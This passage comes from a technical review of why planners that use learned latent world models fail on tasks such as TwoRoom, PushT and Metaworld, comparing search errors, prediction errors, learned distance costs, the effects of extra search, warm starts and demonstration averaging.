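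It is less certain that exact predictions hurt. At an offset of 25, the L2 planner failed on 16 pairs with exact predictions and on 8 with the learned predictor. It solved 11 pairs only with the learned predictor and 3 only with exact predictions. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. However, success also drops with exact predictions at the two longer offsets.

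You et al. looked at where the agent stopped in the 16 failures. From each stopping point, moving straight towards the goal would first have raised the L2 cost, which fell below its starting value only very close to the goal. In the 11 cases that the learned predictor solved, the agent had stopped beside the doorway, 32 to 68 pixels from the goal. As a possible explanation, based on the routes and the cost maps, they suggest that prediction errors may have made a plan that moved towards the goal appear to have a lower L2 cost than one that stayed put, although the exact costs favoured staying. If so, the prediction errors happened to offset the error in the L2 cost.

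Prediction errors also matter on Cube and PushT. With the L2 cost, exact predictions raised success by 7 to 12 points on Cube. On PushT, they raised it by 4 and 15 points at the two shorter offsets but made no real difference at an offset of 100.

The two faults also compound. On Cube at an offset of 100, exact predictions alone add 7 points and the graph cost alone adds 19, but together they add 43. A better predictor helps more once the distance is right, because the planner can then use the accurate forecasts. So no fixed share of the failures can be attributed to the predictor. TwoRoom shows the same effect. At an offset of 75 under the graph cost, the agent still got stuck against the wall beside the doorway in 6 pairs with the learned predictor, and exact predictions solved all 6.

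Even with both improvements, the planner missed about a quarter of the Cube goals and nearly two thirds of the PushT goals at the longest offset. The experiment can't show whether the search or the graph cost caused these failures.

### Scoring a plan that is known to work

Jia and colleagues examined individual failures instead of success rates. For most of their tasks, they took a short stretch of a recorded demonstration, replayed its actions from its first state and used the final image as the goal. The recorded actions are then a known solution that fits into a single plan. Whenever CEM failed, the researchers ran the known solution through the planner's predictor and cost, and compared its predicted cost with those of the candidates CEM had tried.

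If the learned distance to the goal is lower for the known solution than for every candidate the planner tried, the case is a *search failure*, since the planner would have chosen the solution had it sampled it. Otherwise it is a *scoring failure*, since the distance for at least one candidate is no greater than for the solution.

They applied this probe to DINO-WM, JEPA-WM, which uses the same ready-made vision features as DINO-WM, and V-JEPA-2-AC, a much larger model trained on recordings of real robots. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, a robot reaches for and picks up a bottle. On Wall, the known solution is a scripted path through the door.

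| Task | Model | Tasks failed | Search failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 34 of 96 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 of 96 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 of 64 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 of 112 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 of 112 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 of 90 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 of 90 | 0 |

On PushT and Wall, most failures are missed solutions. On Metaworld and RoboCasa, none are.

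A second experiment supports the PushT result. On 64 other PushT tasks, Jia and colleagues ran 900 of the 9,000 candidates that CEM had scored for each task. The candidate with the lowest predicted cost succeeded on 44 tasks. On 17 of the remaining 20, all 900 candidates failed, so ranking them better could not have helped. The probe labelled the same 17 tasks as search failures. The researchers also ran 100 noisy copies of each known solution. When one copy succeeded and another for the same task failed, the successful one had the lower predicted cost in 94.7% of pairs. The cost on PushT therefore works well close to a solution, and CEM fails because its search doesn't get that close.

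On Metaworld, the cost is sound when it is computed from real outcomes. The researchers carried out several plans for each task with DINO-WM, including CEM's choice and segments of demonstrations, and measured the latent distance between the image each plan reached and the goal. They evaluated the cost by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A perfect cost scores 1 and random ranking scores 0.5. The cost scored 0.94 when computed from real outcomes, but 0.54 when computed from the predicted outcomes of the same plans.

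In a door-opening task, the model predicted a cost of 0.79 for CEM's plan and 1.00 for the known solution, so the planner chose CEM's plan. When the robot carried it out, the door opened much less than predicted, and the real-outcome cost was 1.67. The known solution's real-outcome cost was 0 because it reproduces the goal.

A scoring failure proves that the predictor made errors of a certain size. Suppose that the known solution has a real-outcome cost of 0, and that every candidate CEM tried has one of at least Δ. The predicted cost is the real-outcome cost plus an error, so if some candidate looks no more expensive than the known solution, then

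error on the known solution − error on the candidate ≥ Δ

For the door, the errors are +1.00 and −0.88. They differ by 1.88, which is more than the gap of 1.67 between the real outcomes.

The AUROC of 0.54 makes the predictor look somewhat worse than it is. CEM selects plans with low predicted costs, so even the failures among them have low predicted costs. A test on a fixed set of plans avoids this. For each of 168 further Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues took the same 30 stretches of demonstrations and selected the one with the lowest cost, calculated first from real outcomes and then from predictions. On 159 tasks, at least one of the 30 worked. Selecting by real-outcome cost found a successful one on 134 tasks with DINO-WM and 135 with JEPA-WM, while selecting by predicted cost did so on 84 and 87. The distance therefore accounts for about 25 missed tasks, and prediction errors for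 about 50 more. The predictions still carried some information, since the median rank correlation between predicted and real-outcome costs within a task was 0.53.

Many of the Metaworld failures occurred because the robot's hand missed its goal. Success in the probe required both the object and the hand to end within 5 cm of their goals. With DINO-WM, only the hand missed in 35 of CEM's 67 failures. When two plans differed only in whether the hand reached its goal, the distance computed from the real outcomes was lower for the successful plan 99% of the time, but the distance computed from the predicted outcomes was lower for it only 34% of the time. The distance therefore does reflect where the hand stops, but the predictions are too inaccurate for the planner to benefit.

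### Making only the predictor worse

PushT and Metaworld differ in many ways, so the kind of failure could depend on the task rather than on the predictor's errors. To check, Jia and colleagues kept the PushT tasks and the planner and degraded only the predictor, by quantising it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. These are the results on 32 tasks:

| Predictor | DINO-WM: scoring failures, as a share of failures | DINO-WM: as a share of all tasks | JEPA-WM: as a share of failures | JEPA-WM: as a share of all tasks |
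|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 22% | 6% | 33% | 6% |
| 6 bits | 80% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 bits | 90% | 59% | 38% | 9% |
| 4 bits | 91% | 91% | 73% | 25% |
| 3 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As the predictor gets worse, scoring failures become the main kind of failure, at 6 bits for DINO-WM and at 4 bits for JEPA-WM. The percentages for JEPA-WM fluctuate at higher precision because there are so few failures. Its 33% at full precision is 2 failures out of 6.

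This is good evidence that prediction error can cause scoring failures, since nothing else about the planner or the tasks changed. It also means "PushT fails by search" describes particular models on PushT. A weaker model would fail there for a different reason. The most effective way to use demonstrations also changed, though that result is less precise.

### What the labels leave open

Each label depends on the known solution and the candidates the researchers compared it with. A different solution might have given a different label, but this seems rare. When Jia and colleagues used other successful plans as the reference, the label stayed the same for all 20 PushT failures, 49 of 50 on Metaworld and 170 of 187 with quantised predictors. For some tasks they had recorded only some of CEM's candidates, so an unrecorded one could in principle have scored better than the known solution. They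 also warn that a search label doesn't mean a larger search will succeed, and that a scoring label doesn't rule out that the search missed some other solution.

The distance can still be at fault when a failure is labelled a search failure. The known solution ends at the goal, so the learned distance from its real outcome to the goal is zero, however badly it ranks other states. If the predictor is accurate, almost any failure on a task with a known solution will therefore be labelled a search failure, even if a spurious basin in the distance drew the search away.

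TwoRoom at an offset of 25 is probably such a case. The recorded episode reaches the goal in 25 steps, the length of one plan. With exact predictions, the recorded actions should therefore have a cost of about zero, lower than that of any plan that stops beside the doorway. By Jia and colleagues' definition, those 16 failures would be search failures. You and colleagues blame the distance for them. The two accounts are compatible, because CEM missed the lower-cost plan and the cost rises on the way to the goal. The failures on Wall look similar. The agent often stays on its own side of the wall, although the scripted path through the door has a lower predicted cost.

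The probe is therefore better at isolating prediction errors than at distinguishing a bad distance from a weak search. Distinguishing those two requires changing the distance while keeping the search the same, as You and colleagues did with the graph cost.

### How a planner finds the predictor's errors

CEM keeps candidates that look good because of errors along with those that are good, and it samples around both. The optimiser's curse can therefore build up over successive rounds as the search moves away from the recorded behaviour.

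On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues found that CEM's best-scoring candidate turned out worse than the model had predicted on 94 of 112 tasks. This happened on 38 tasks when the researchers used the model to choose only among stretches of demonstrations, and on 16 when they picked the stretch without the model, by matching the hand's start and goal positions.

On RoboCasa, the prediction error grew with the distance between a candidate's actions and the nearest demonstration, with a rank correlation of 0.39 for DINO-WM and 0.56 for V-JEPA-2-AC. Both models also underestimated the effect of moving, typically predicting 30% to 40% of the real latent change relative to standing still. A plan that would reach the goal can then appear to fall well short.

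One remedy is to train the predictor on the states that the planner visits, as *Closing the Train-Test Gap* (2025) proposes. If a plan looks good only because of a prediction error, carrying it out produces data that contradict the prediction, and further training can remove the error. The next search may find a different error, so this may take several rounds, each of which requires running bad plans in a simulator or on a robot. Retraining addresses scoring failures, but it can't correct a distance that ranks real outcomes in the wrong order. On TwoRoom, the L2 planner got stuck even with perfect predictions.

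A simpler kind of retraining also helped on RoboCasa. Jia and colleagues trained the two predictors further on demonstrations from the test kitchen and tested them on demonstrations they had not seen. CEM's successes rose from 75 to 82 of 90 tasks with DINO-WM and from 80 to 84 with V-JEPA-2-AC. These gains look small partly because a robot that stands still already solves 69 of the tasks. In 15 of 24 cases from a separate set of tasks, the retrained DINO-WM gave the known solution a lower cost than every candidate that CEM had found with the original model. The original model did so in none. The extra data came from human demonstrators, so this result doesn't show how much training on the planner's own mistakes would help.

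### Goals beyond the horizon

A single plan can always reach the goal in the probe's tasks, but *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* studies cases where it can't. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar trained predictors on top of five ready-made vision encoders and tested them on Metaworld, with a horizon of five control steps. At points along expert demonstrations, they took a later frame as the target and compared the expert's next actions with 100 random action sequences. They call a target *plannable* if, on average, at most 10% of the random sequences come closer to it in the model's predictions than the expert's actions do.

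By this test, the planner could rank actions reliably for targets 5 to 10 steps ahead, depending on the encoder, but the tasks take experts 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but did not extend the range. Training the predictor on its own outputs over five steps, to help it cope with its own errors, extended the range from 5 to 10 steps for the most consistent encoder. Training over twenty steps did not extend it further. When the researchers let the model predict all the way to the target, it ranked expert actions reliably at least 20 steps ahead. So the predictor was good enough for distant targets, and the five-step comparison was limiting the range.

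They then replaced the predictor with the simulator and, unlike You and colleagues, also replaced the latent distance with the true distance of the hand and the objects from their target positions. With both parts exact, success still fell from 92% for targets 5 steps ahead to 41% for targets 20 steps ahead. The learned model did about as well at 20 steps, with 40% success.

Even the true spatial distance to the goal is a proxy cost, because it doesn't count the remaining steps. A gripper may have to move away from the target to line up a grasp, and a five-step plan that makes this detour scores worse than one that doesn't. Good and bad plans can also end at nearly the same distance from a faraway target. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* reports that distance falls almost steadily along expert demonstrations, which suggests that such near-ties may be the more common problem.

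When the planner worked only from its own predictions after the first image, with the final goal as its target, it succeeded in 23% of episodes. Letting it observe the real outcome after every step, which stops prediction errors from building up, raised this only to 30%. With a horizon of thirty steps, the same change raised success from 36% to 52%. Correcting the model's errors helped more once a plan could get near the goal, much as exact predictions on Cube helped more with a better distance.

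### Why the studies disagree

How far away the goal is explains much of the disagreement. When a plan can reach the goal, the learned distance mainly has to separate outcomes that reach it from outcomes that miss it. The AUROC of 0.94 on Metaworld measures this easier skill, and doesn't show that the distance could guide a robot through a long task. Under Metaworld's usual protocol, in which the goal is 100 steps away and a plan covers 30, Jia and colleagues found that the expert's first 30 actions did not have a lower predicted cost than CEM's candidates in any of the 44 failures.

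A planner can reach a goal beyond its horizon. On TwoRoom, the planner using the graph cost and exact predictions solved every pair at an offset of 75, three times the length of a plan. At that distance it needs a cost that keeps falling along the route, and neither the L2 cost nor the true distance in space does so reliably.

Prediction errors can also matter more when the goal is farther away, because they have more steps in which to grow. When Jia and colleagues doubled the PushT goal distance to 60 steps and lengthened the plans to match, scoring failures rose from 3 of DINO-WM's 20 failures to 13 of 25. With JEPA-WM, 18 of 19 failures were still search failures, so the effect depends on the model.

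Whether failures come from the distance or the prediction depends partly on the task, because some worlds are easier to predict. In TwoRoom, a dot moves simply across a floor plan, so the predictor causes few failures and the walls reveal errors in the learned distance. When a robot pushes or grasps an object, a small prediction error can determine whether it makes contact, and exact predictions help on both Cube and PushT.

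The models have different weaknesses too. Hu, Dubost and colleagues found that on PushT, DINO-WM has the better distance and LeWM the better predictions. A planner with DINO-WM should therefore suffer more from prediction errors and one with LeWM more from its distance, which is roughly what the two groups report. But You and colleagues tested only LeWM, and Jia and colleagues did not test it, so their results can't separate the effect of the model from that of the task. Haoran Li's *Where Does Latent Planning Fail?* (2026) divides the loss in decision quality between prediction, distance and search. According to Jia and colleagues, it also finds that the main source of the loss changes with the conditions.

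## Does more search make the outcome worse?

Researchers can test for Goodhart's law by making a planner search harder while keeping the model, the cost and the tasks the same. They then compare the predicted cost of the chosen plan with what happens when the agent carries it out. If the predicted and real-outcome costs both fall, the extra search helps. If the predicted cost falls but the real-outcome cost stays the same, the extra search is wasted but harmless. The extra search does harm only if the real-outcome cost rises or the agent succeeds less often.

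### Four times as many candidates

Jia and colleagues raised the number of candidates in each CEM round from 300 to 1,200 and kept the numbers of rounds and elites the same. The costs below are medians for the lowest-cost candidate in the final round. The successes are for the plan that CEM returns, which is the mean of its last distribution. The last column gives the rank correlation, across tasks, between the change in predicted cost and the change in real-outcome cost.

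| Task and model | Predicted cost | Real-outcome cost | Successes | Correlation of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 0.067 → 0.059 | 0.170 → 0.126 | 62 → 70 of 96 | 0.51 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 0.081 → 0.072 | 0.112 → 0.109 | 68 → 70 of 96 | 0.24 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 0.317 → 0.308 | 0.628 → 0.667 | 45 → 43 of 112 | −0.10 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 0.345 → 0.335 | 0.664 → 0.664 | 27 → 34 of 112 | −0.02 |

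On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks with each model, but the real-outcome cost did not fall correspondingly. With DINO-WM, the median real-outcome cost rose by 6%. The planner solved 11 tasks that it had failed with the smaller search and failed 13 that it had solved, a difference well within chance. With JEPA-WM, it gained 15 tasks and lost 8. If the extra search made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 21% of the time, and in nine of the 15 gains the hand or the object ended within half a centimetre of the 5 cm limit. The extra search therefore did little to improve outcomes on Metaworld, and the evidence that it made them worse is weak.

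On PushT, both costs fell and successes rose, but the improvement was modest for four times the work. Across the two models, the larger search solved 19 tasks that the smaller one had failed, and failed 9 that the smaller one had solved.

A larger CEM run draws different samples than a smaller one and often settles on a different plan, so the real-outcome cost on any one task can rise or fall by chance. Jia and colleagues therefore base their claim on the correlations, which they predicted before measuring any real-outcome cost of the larger search. They expected values above 0.2 on PushT and below 0.2 on Metaworld, and all four matched. The difference between the two environments is clear for DINO-WM but could still be due to chance for JEPA-WM.

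A larger search with LeWM's L2 cost is a poor substitute for a better cost. You et al. found that the L2 cost still performed worse than the graph cost, even with four times as many candidates. If the agent is stuck in a spurious basin, a more thorough search may only find the bottom of that basin more precisely.

### More options from a fixed set

In a test that varies only the number of plans, the larger set must contain the smaller one. Jia and colleagues ran such a test on 65 PushT tasks. They ran CEM several times with DINO-WM, pooled the candidates from all the final rounds, and carried out the one with the smallest learned distance to the goal. The planner solved 47 tasks with one search, 48 with two and 51 with four, and each time it still solved every task it had solved with fewer searches.

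On Metaworld, each model chose among 30 stretches of recorded demonstrations. DINO-WM's choices solved 50% of tasks and JEPA-WM's solved 52%, little better than the 45% solved by choosing at random.

Those averages combine two opposite effects. As the number of windows grew, success rose from 47% to 63% on the tasks where DINO-WM ranked the windows best, but fell from 42% to 32% on the tasks where it ranked them worst. That drop is the most direct sign of harm in these experiments, since only the number of windows changed. But Jia and colleagues sorted the tasks after seeing the real outcomes, so tasks on which the ranking happened to fail were bound to end up in the worst group. A planner in use could not determine which group its task belonged to.

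### More effort on one decision

*When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) varies the effort spent on a single plan. The planner uses LeWM's L2 cost on PushT, but improves its plan with a network of 1,505 parameters instead of CEM. At each update, the network uses the slope of the cost to adjust every number in the plan. The planner then carries out the first part of the lowest-cost plan it has scored.

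Chen replayed the same first ten actions in each test and then gave the next plan 4, 8 or 12 updates. Every later plan got 8 updates. The 16 tests covered eight scenes, each with two versions of the predictor.

The agent succeeded 9 times with 4 updates, 8 times with 8 updates and 7 times with 12. The additional updates turned no failures into successes, and both new failures came from the same scene. With one predictor, going from 4 updates to 8 lowered the plan's predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3, but the agent went from success to failure. With the other, going from 8 to 12 lowered it from 21.7 to 7.5, and the agent again went from success to failure.

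These two cases show that a much lower predicted cost can come before a worse outcome. We can't estimate how often that happens from one scene in eight. We also can't identify the cause, because the agent made several more plans after the one Chen changed. Chen's possible explanations include prediction errors, the geometry of the learned distance, contact with the block and those later decisions.

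### Following the gradient

A planner can also search harder by following the slope of the predicted cost. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, asked whether this works better than drawing more samples. They first showed how much one early ranking matters, because CEM samples each round around the previous round's elites.

One experiment tested the effect of the model's ranking errors by letting the simulator pick the elites in the first of four search rounds, while the model picked them in the other three. The same hand-written cost scored both predicted and real movements, so the ranking errors came from the predictions. Correcting the first round lowered the real cost of the final plan in all 12 combinations of task and training run. A planner cannot make this correction itself, because it would have to try out every candidate first.

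The main comparison used 52 trained copies of TD-MPC2, a world model that learns to predict rewards and long-term value. TD-MPC2 has no goal image, so its predicted score is a different kind of proxy from latent distance. In each round, the planner took two gradient steps from each of the eight best candidates and added the results to the pool. A second planner used the same budget to try extra random candidates.

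On the ten copies where gradients most improved the model's own score, the real return rose by an average of 67.8 points, on a scale that runs to about 1,000. On the other 42, the average change was 0.2 points. A few copies did worse with gradients. One fell by 41 points, but that could be noise because the standard error was 24.

Lowering the proxy further often improved the outcome here and rarely made it clearly worse. One possible reason is that TD-MPC2 collects its training data by acting on its own plans, which exposes its prediction errors, whereas LeWM trains on fixed recordings.

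Even so, larger predicted improvements did not reliably go with larger real ones when Cai and colleagues tested this on 24 further copies. The results also depended heavily on the search settings. On a task where a humanoid has to stand, gradients initially did 107 points worse than extra sampling. After the researchers retuned how widely the planner samples at the start and how far each gradient step goes, gradients did 60 points better.

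### Searching less

A shorter search can miss good plans and still exploit errors in the proxy. Jia and colleagues cut the candidates per round from 300 to 60 and then to 30 on 28 Metaworld practice tasks. At both smaller sizes, successes fell from 13 to 9 with DINO-WM and from 11 to 8 with JEPA-WM. In every failed attempt, even the smallest search, with 450 candidates in all, found plans that the model wrongly scored as better than the known solution.

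A short search works better when it starts from a good plan. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) starts from five plans proposed by a trained policy and improves each with a single gradient step. This takes 15 evaluations of the world model per decision, compared with 9,216 for the sampling planner that TD-MPC2 normally uses. With a strong policy, it scored 20.5% higher on average than the sampling planner across 24 tasks. With TD-MPC2's weaker policy, the short search did worse than sampling, and more gradient steps could improve its results.

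Spieler and Behnke also varied the number of steps and the horizon on three tasks, and found that increasing either sometimes lowered the score. They suspect that model errors are the cause, especially when the planner looks further ahead than the model predicted in training. The right amount of search therefore depends on the task, the model and the starting plan. The stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues derived for rewards avoids trial and error, but it requires knowing in advance how far the proxy can be wrong.

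Chen reports a more extreme comparison on 16 PushT scenes. A standard gradient method planned for 218 seconds and solved 7, while LePlanner, a trained planner with 6.8 million parameters, took under 6 seconds and solved all 16. The two methods differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of search effort, and Chen could not rule out that the scenes were in the released models' training data. A short search also depends more on its starting plan, because it can't do much to repair a poor one, and someone has to train the policy or planner that proposes that plan.

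### Penalising uncertain plans

A planner can also search as hard as before but pay a price for plans that the model is unsure about. Spieler and Behnke estimate uncertainty from several value networks trained on the same task. If the networks disagree about how good a predicted state is, the planner subtracts

0.01 × (average estimate) × (standard deviation of the estimates)

from the plan's score.

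The penalty's benefit was small and inconsistent. Removing it from the planner with the strong policy lowered the score by 1% to 3% on three of four tasks. On the fourth, pressing a button, the success rate rose from 67% to 100%, although with only three training runs, a single run could account for the change. Adding the same penalty to the ordinary sampling planners slightly helped one on two of three groups of tasks and hurt the other on all three. The penalty mattered more when the planner also gathered the training data.

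The penalty requires several networks, and it steers the planner away from unfamiliar plans even when they are good. It also stays low when all the networks make the same mistake, because their estimates agree. It would not get LeWM out of the traps on TwoRoom, which remained even with exact predictions.

### Starting from demonstrations

A planner can also reduce prediction errors by staying close to recorded behaviour. Jia and colleagues find recorded windows in which the robot's hand, or the pusher, starts and ends in roughly the right places. Their *warm start* replaces a third of the candidates in CEM's first round with 100 of these windows. The search then continues as usual, with the same total number of candidates.

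Warm-starting the search helped far more than quadrupling the amount of search. On PushT, successes rose from 62 to 80 of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 79 with JEPA-WM. On Wall they rose from 39 to 59 of 64, and on the 112 Metaworld tasks they rose from 45 to 88 with DINO-WM and from 27 to 72 with JEPA-WM. Warm-starting made little difference on RoboCasa. On Metaworld, the warm-started search reached predicted costs as low as those of ordinary CEM, but near the demonstrations, where a low predicted cost was more likely to be accurate.

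The result depends on when the windows are added. When Jia and colleagues added them only after CEM had finished, and selected the plan with the lowest predicted distance to the goal overall, PushT successes rose to 78 and 82 without losing any of CEM's. On Metaworld, the selected plan was a window on only one of 112 tasks with DINO-WM and on none with JEPA-WM. By then CEM had found plans whose predicted distances were too low, and lower than those of any accurately scored plan.

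A warm start limits the search's ability to find plans unlike the recorded ones, and on PushT it failed on 9 of the 130 tasks that ordinary CEM had solved. It also needs recordings that resemble the task. When the PushT goal was 60 steps away instead of 30, the closest recorded window solved only 1 of 32 tasks.

### Why an average can beat a choice

The most drastic remedy is to drop both the search and the model. Jia and colleagues took the 30 closest windows, averaged their actions step by step and executed the result. They had picked this method from ten kinds of average using practice tasks, so they tested it on 168 new Metaworld tasks. It solved 127, compared with 84 and 87 when they used each of the two models to select from the same 30 windows.

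A simple calculation explains how this can happen. Suppose each window misses the goal by an offset b that all the windows share, plus a random deviation of its own with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Let the real cost be the square of the miss. If the model's ranking is useless, its choice amounts to a random pick, and the expected costs are

random pick: b² + s²

average of K windows: b² + s²/K

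With b = 1 cm, s = 4 cm and K = 30, the expected cost is 17 for the random pick and 1.5 for the average. The typical miss falls from 4.1 cm to 1.2 cm. Averaging cancels most of the scatter without knowing which window is good. An accurate model could do better by choosing a window whose deviation cancels the shared offset.

The results fit this account. Jia and colleagues split the 336 combinations of task and model into thirds by how well the model ranked the windows. In the worst third, the model's choice solved 42 of 112 and the average solved 86. In the best third, the model's choice solved 66, the average solved 80, and a warm start from the same windows solved 82.

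Part of the average's advantage, though, comes from the lookup using the hand's goal position, which the hand must reach to pass the success test. CEM's objective also includes that position, but it contributes only about 0.002% of the total. When the lookup left it out, the average solved only 13 of the 168 tasks. In more than half of the cases where the average succeeded and the ordinary warm start failed, the warm start put the object in the right place but not the hand. When only the object's position is counted, the average's lead over the warm start could be due to chance, but its lead over the model's choice remains clear.

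### Where averaging fails

The successes below show that averaging is far from a general solution. The warm start on Metaworld uses only demonstrations of the same task, while the average draws on all 42 kinds of task.

| Task and model | Warm start | Average of 30 windows | Closest window |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 80 of 96 | 44 | 39 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 79 of 96 | 44 | 39 |
| Wall, DINO-WM | 59 of 64 | 3 | 2 |
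| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 100 of 168 | 127 | 93 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 102 of 168 | 127 | 93 |
| RoboCasa, DINO-WM | 77 of 90 | 88 | 88 |
| RoboCasa, V-JEPA-2-AC | 77 of 90 | 88 | 88 |

The calculation assumes that all the windows scatter around one solution and that a small deviation does little harm. Both assumptions fail on Wall. Suppose the agent has to move 10 units up to reach the level of the door, then 10 units right to pass through it. One recording goes up during steps 1 to 10 and right during steps 11 to 20. Another waits for ten steps and then does the same. Both get the agent through the door. An agent that follows their average has risen only 5 units by step 10, when it starts to drift right, so it hits the wall below the door. On PushT, averaging blurs the timing of the pusher's contact with the block, and a slightly mistimed push can turn the block the wrong way.

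The average also rules out any plan that is not already in the recordings, and it needs a dense supply of recordings. The Metaworld collection has 300 demonstrations for each of 42 tasks. With only the demonstrations of the task at hand, the average solved 79 of the 168 tasks instead of 127. A policy trained on the same demonstrations did about as well as the average, and on RoboCasa, copying the closest window matched the average.

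Whether to trust the model or the average depends on the model's quality as well as the task. Jia and colleagues tested this on 96 new PushT episodes with their quantised predictors. The average uses no model, so it solved 53 episodes at every precision. With DINO-WM, the warm start solved 86 episodes at full precision, 57 at 6 bits, 44 at 5 bits and 6 at 4 bits. With JEPA-WM, it still solved 67 at 4 bits, but only 1 at 3 bits.

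They had fixed a rule in advance for choosing between the two. It picks the average when the share of practice tasks that CEM fails through bad scoring is at least as large as the share that the average fails, and the warm start otherwise. Over all ten combinations of model and precision, following the rule solved 678 of 960 episodes, compared with 517 for always using the warm start and 530 for always averaging. However, comparing the success rates of CEM and the average on practice tasks picked the same method in every setting they ran, so the choice doesn't require diagnosing the failures.

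## Can the distance be replaced while the model stays as it is?

On TwoRoom, LeWM predicts well and its latents encode the agent's position, but the squared distance between latents is a poor way to use that information. The smallest repair is to replace only the distance formula. The encoder, the predictor and CEM stay the same, and the planner uses a different function to score each predicted final latent against the goal latent. The world model needs no retraining, so testing such a repair takes little compute, and Singh ran every experiment on a laptop without a graphics card.

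### Decoding the position

The simpler of Singh's two replacements uses the linear formula that recovers the dot's position from a latent:

1. Fit the formula to images of the dot at known positions by ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large coefficients.
2. During planning, apply the formula to the predicted final latent and to the goal latent.
3. Score the candidate by the straight-line distance between the two decoded positions.

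On TwoRoom goals 100 steps away, scoring decoded positions raised success from 26% to 88%, and the planner still reached every goal it had reached with the L2 cost.

This cost requires someone to decide which quantities matter and to supply their true values for training. It also does not account for the wall, because the straight-line distance between two positions is the same with or without a wall between them.

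### Predicting the number of steps

Singh's other replacement needs no positions. It is a small neural network that takes two latents and estimates how many steps separate them:

1. Pick two frames from the same recorded episode and encode them with the frozen encoder.
2. Train the network to output the number of frames between them.
3. Combine its outputs for both orders of the two latents, so that the estimate from A to B equals the estimate from B to A.
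4. During planning, apply the network to the predicted final latent and the goal latent.

On episodes outside its training data, the network's estimates were off by about 13 frames on average.

| Cost | Correlation with straight-line distance | Cost across the wall, relative to the same room | Success at offset 25 | Success at offset 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 94% | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 92% | 88% |
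| Predicted steps | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% | 98% |

The step network predicts straight-line distance less accurately than the decoded positions do, but the planner reaches more goals with it. Singh attributes this to the wall. The recorded agents had to walk through the door to get past it, so their frames on opposite sides were more steps apart. For pairs of positions 40 to 60 units apart, the network's estimate averages 35 steps when both are in the same room and 45 when the wall separates them. Across all separations, the estimate is 24% higher for pairs on opposite sides. Some of the network's apparent errors in straight-line distance therefore correctly reflect the longer walk through the door.

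The lead over decoded positions is only 5 attempts out of 50, which could be chance. An average increase of 24% is also far too small for the worst cases, such as the dot pressed against the wall in the earlier example, which would need a cost seven times as high. The average includes many pairs with the door close to the line between them, so it doesn't show how well the network handles long detours.

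The straight-line distance between decoded positions may work so well, despite ignoring the wall, because a single plan can cover a long distance. The dot in the recordings moves about 6 pixels per step, so a 25-step plan can cover up to about 150 pixels. That is often enough to go through the door and end closer to the goal in a straight line, and the planner scores only the end point.

With the step network, the agent typically reached the goal in 24 to 49 steps, even though the goals were 100 steps away in the recordings. When Singh cut the budget from 150 steps to 50, the agent still reached 92% of the goals, compared with 20% with the L2 cost. The agents that made the recordings had evidently taken many more steps than necessary.

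### Testing what the step labels contribute

Three months earlier, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had tested the same idea with more controls in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*. Their network takes both latents, their difference and the absolute value of that difference, and outputs a non-negative number. They call it a trajectory reachability metric (TRM), though they note that it is not a metric in the mathematical sense. To make a training pair, they draw an episode, then a gap of anywhere from one step to the episode's full length, and then a starting frame, and they use the gap as the label. The main version trains on 100,000 such pairs.

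The test of TRM used 100 start-goal pairs in TwoRoom, 120 to 205 pixels apart by the shortest path, with half the pairs on opposite sides of the wall. The agent had 50 steps, enough for two plans. Over three training runs of LeWM, the success rate averaged 7.0% with the L2 cost and 97.0% with TRM.

Some training pairs could have come from the same episodes as the test pairs, so Li and colleagues removed all 193 of those episodes and retrained, which gave 96.7% success. They also trained identical networks on the same frames with the step-count labels shuffled, and these never reached a goal, so the improvement depends on the step counts and not just on adding a network. The same recipe raised success with PLDM from 32.7% to 84.0%.

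A further test split the difference between a predicted latent and the goal latent into the two directions that a linear formula uses to compute position and the remaining 190. The two position directions contributed less than 1% of the squared distance, but a planner that used only those directions reached 90.8% of goals. A planner that used only the other 190 reached 1.7%, the same as with the full L2 cost. The corkscrew encoder illustrates the same problem, which this test measured in a trained model.

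The network needs examples of long distances. When Li and colleagues limited the training pairs to gaps of at most 50 steps, success on a related test set fell from 97.5% to 36.7%.

It also needs training examples from the places that connect one region to another. The test of this used true path lengths as labels, so that only the choice of training states differed. A network trained only on states more than 95 pixels from the door solved none of the 100 test pairs. Another, trained on the same number of states but with half of them within 70 pixels of the door, solved all 100.

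A network trained with path-length labels on the original layout worked only partly on new ones. When the door moved along the wall, it solved 70% and 44% of the pairs, compared with 7% and 4% for the L2 cost. It solved none when the wall was turned sideways. The world model had not trained on these layouts either, so errors in its predictions may have contributed to the failures.

### Step counts are a proxy too

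The number of steps between two frames in a recording is an upper limit on the number needed, because the recorded agent may have wandered. Suppose half the recordings from A to B take 10 steps and half take 30, while every recording from C to B takes 12. A network that minimises squared error learns a distance of 20 for A and 12 for C. It then ranks C as closer to B, even though B can be reached from A in 10 steps, because the learned distance partly measures how the recorded agent behaved.

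In the TwoRoom data, the rank correlation between recorded gaps and true path lengths was 0.88 over all pairs but only 0.20 among pairs 76 to 100 steps apart. As labels, the gaps reliably distinguish near states from far ones but are a poor guide to which of two distant states is farther.

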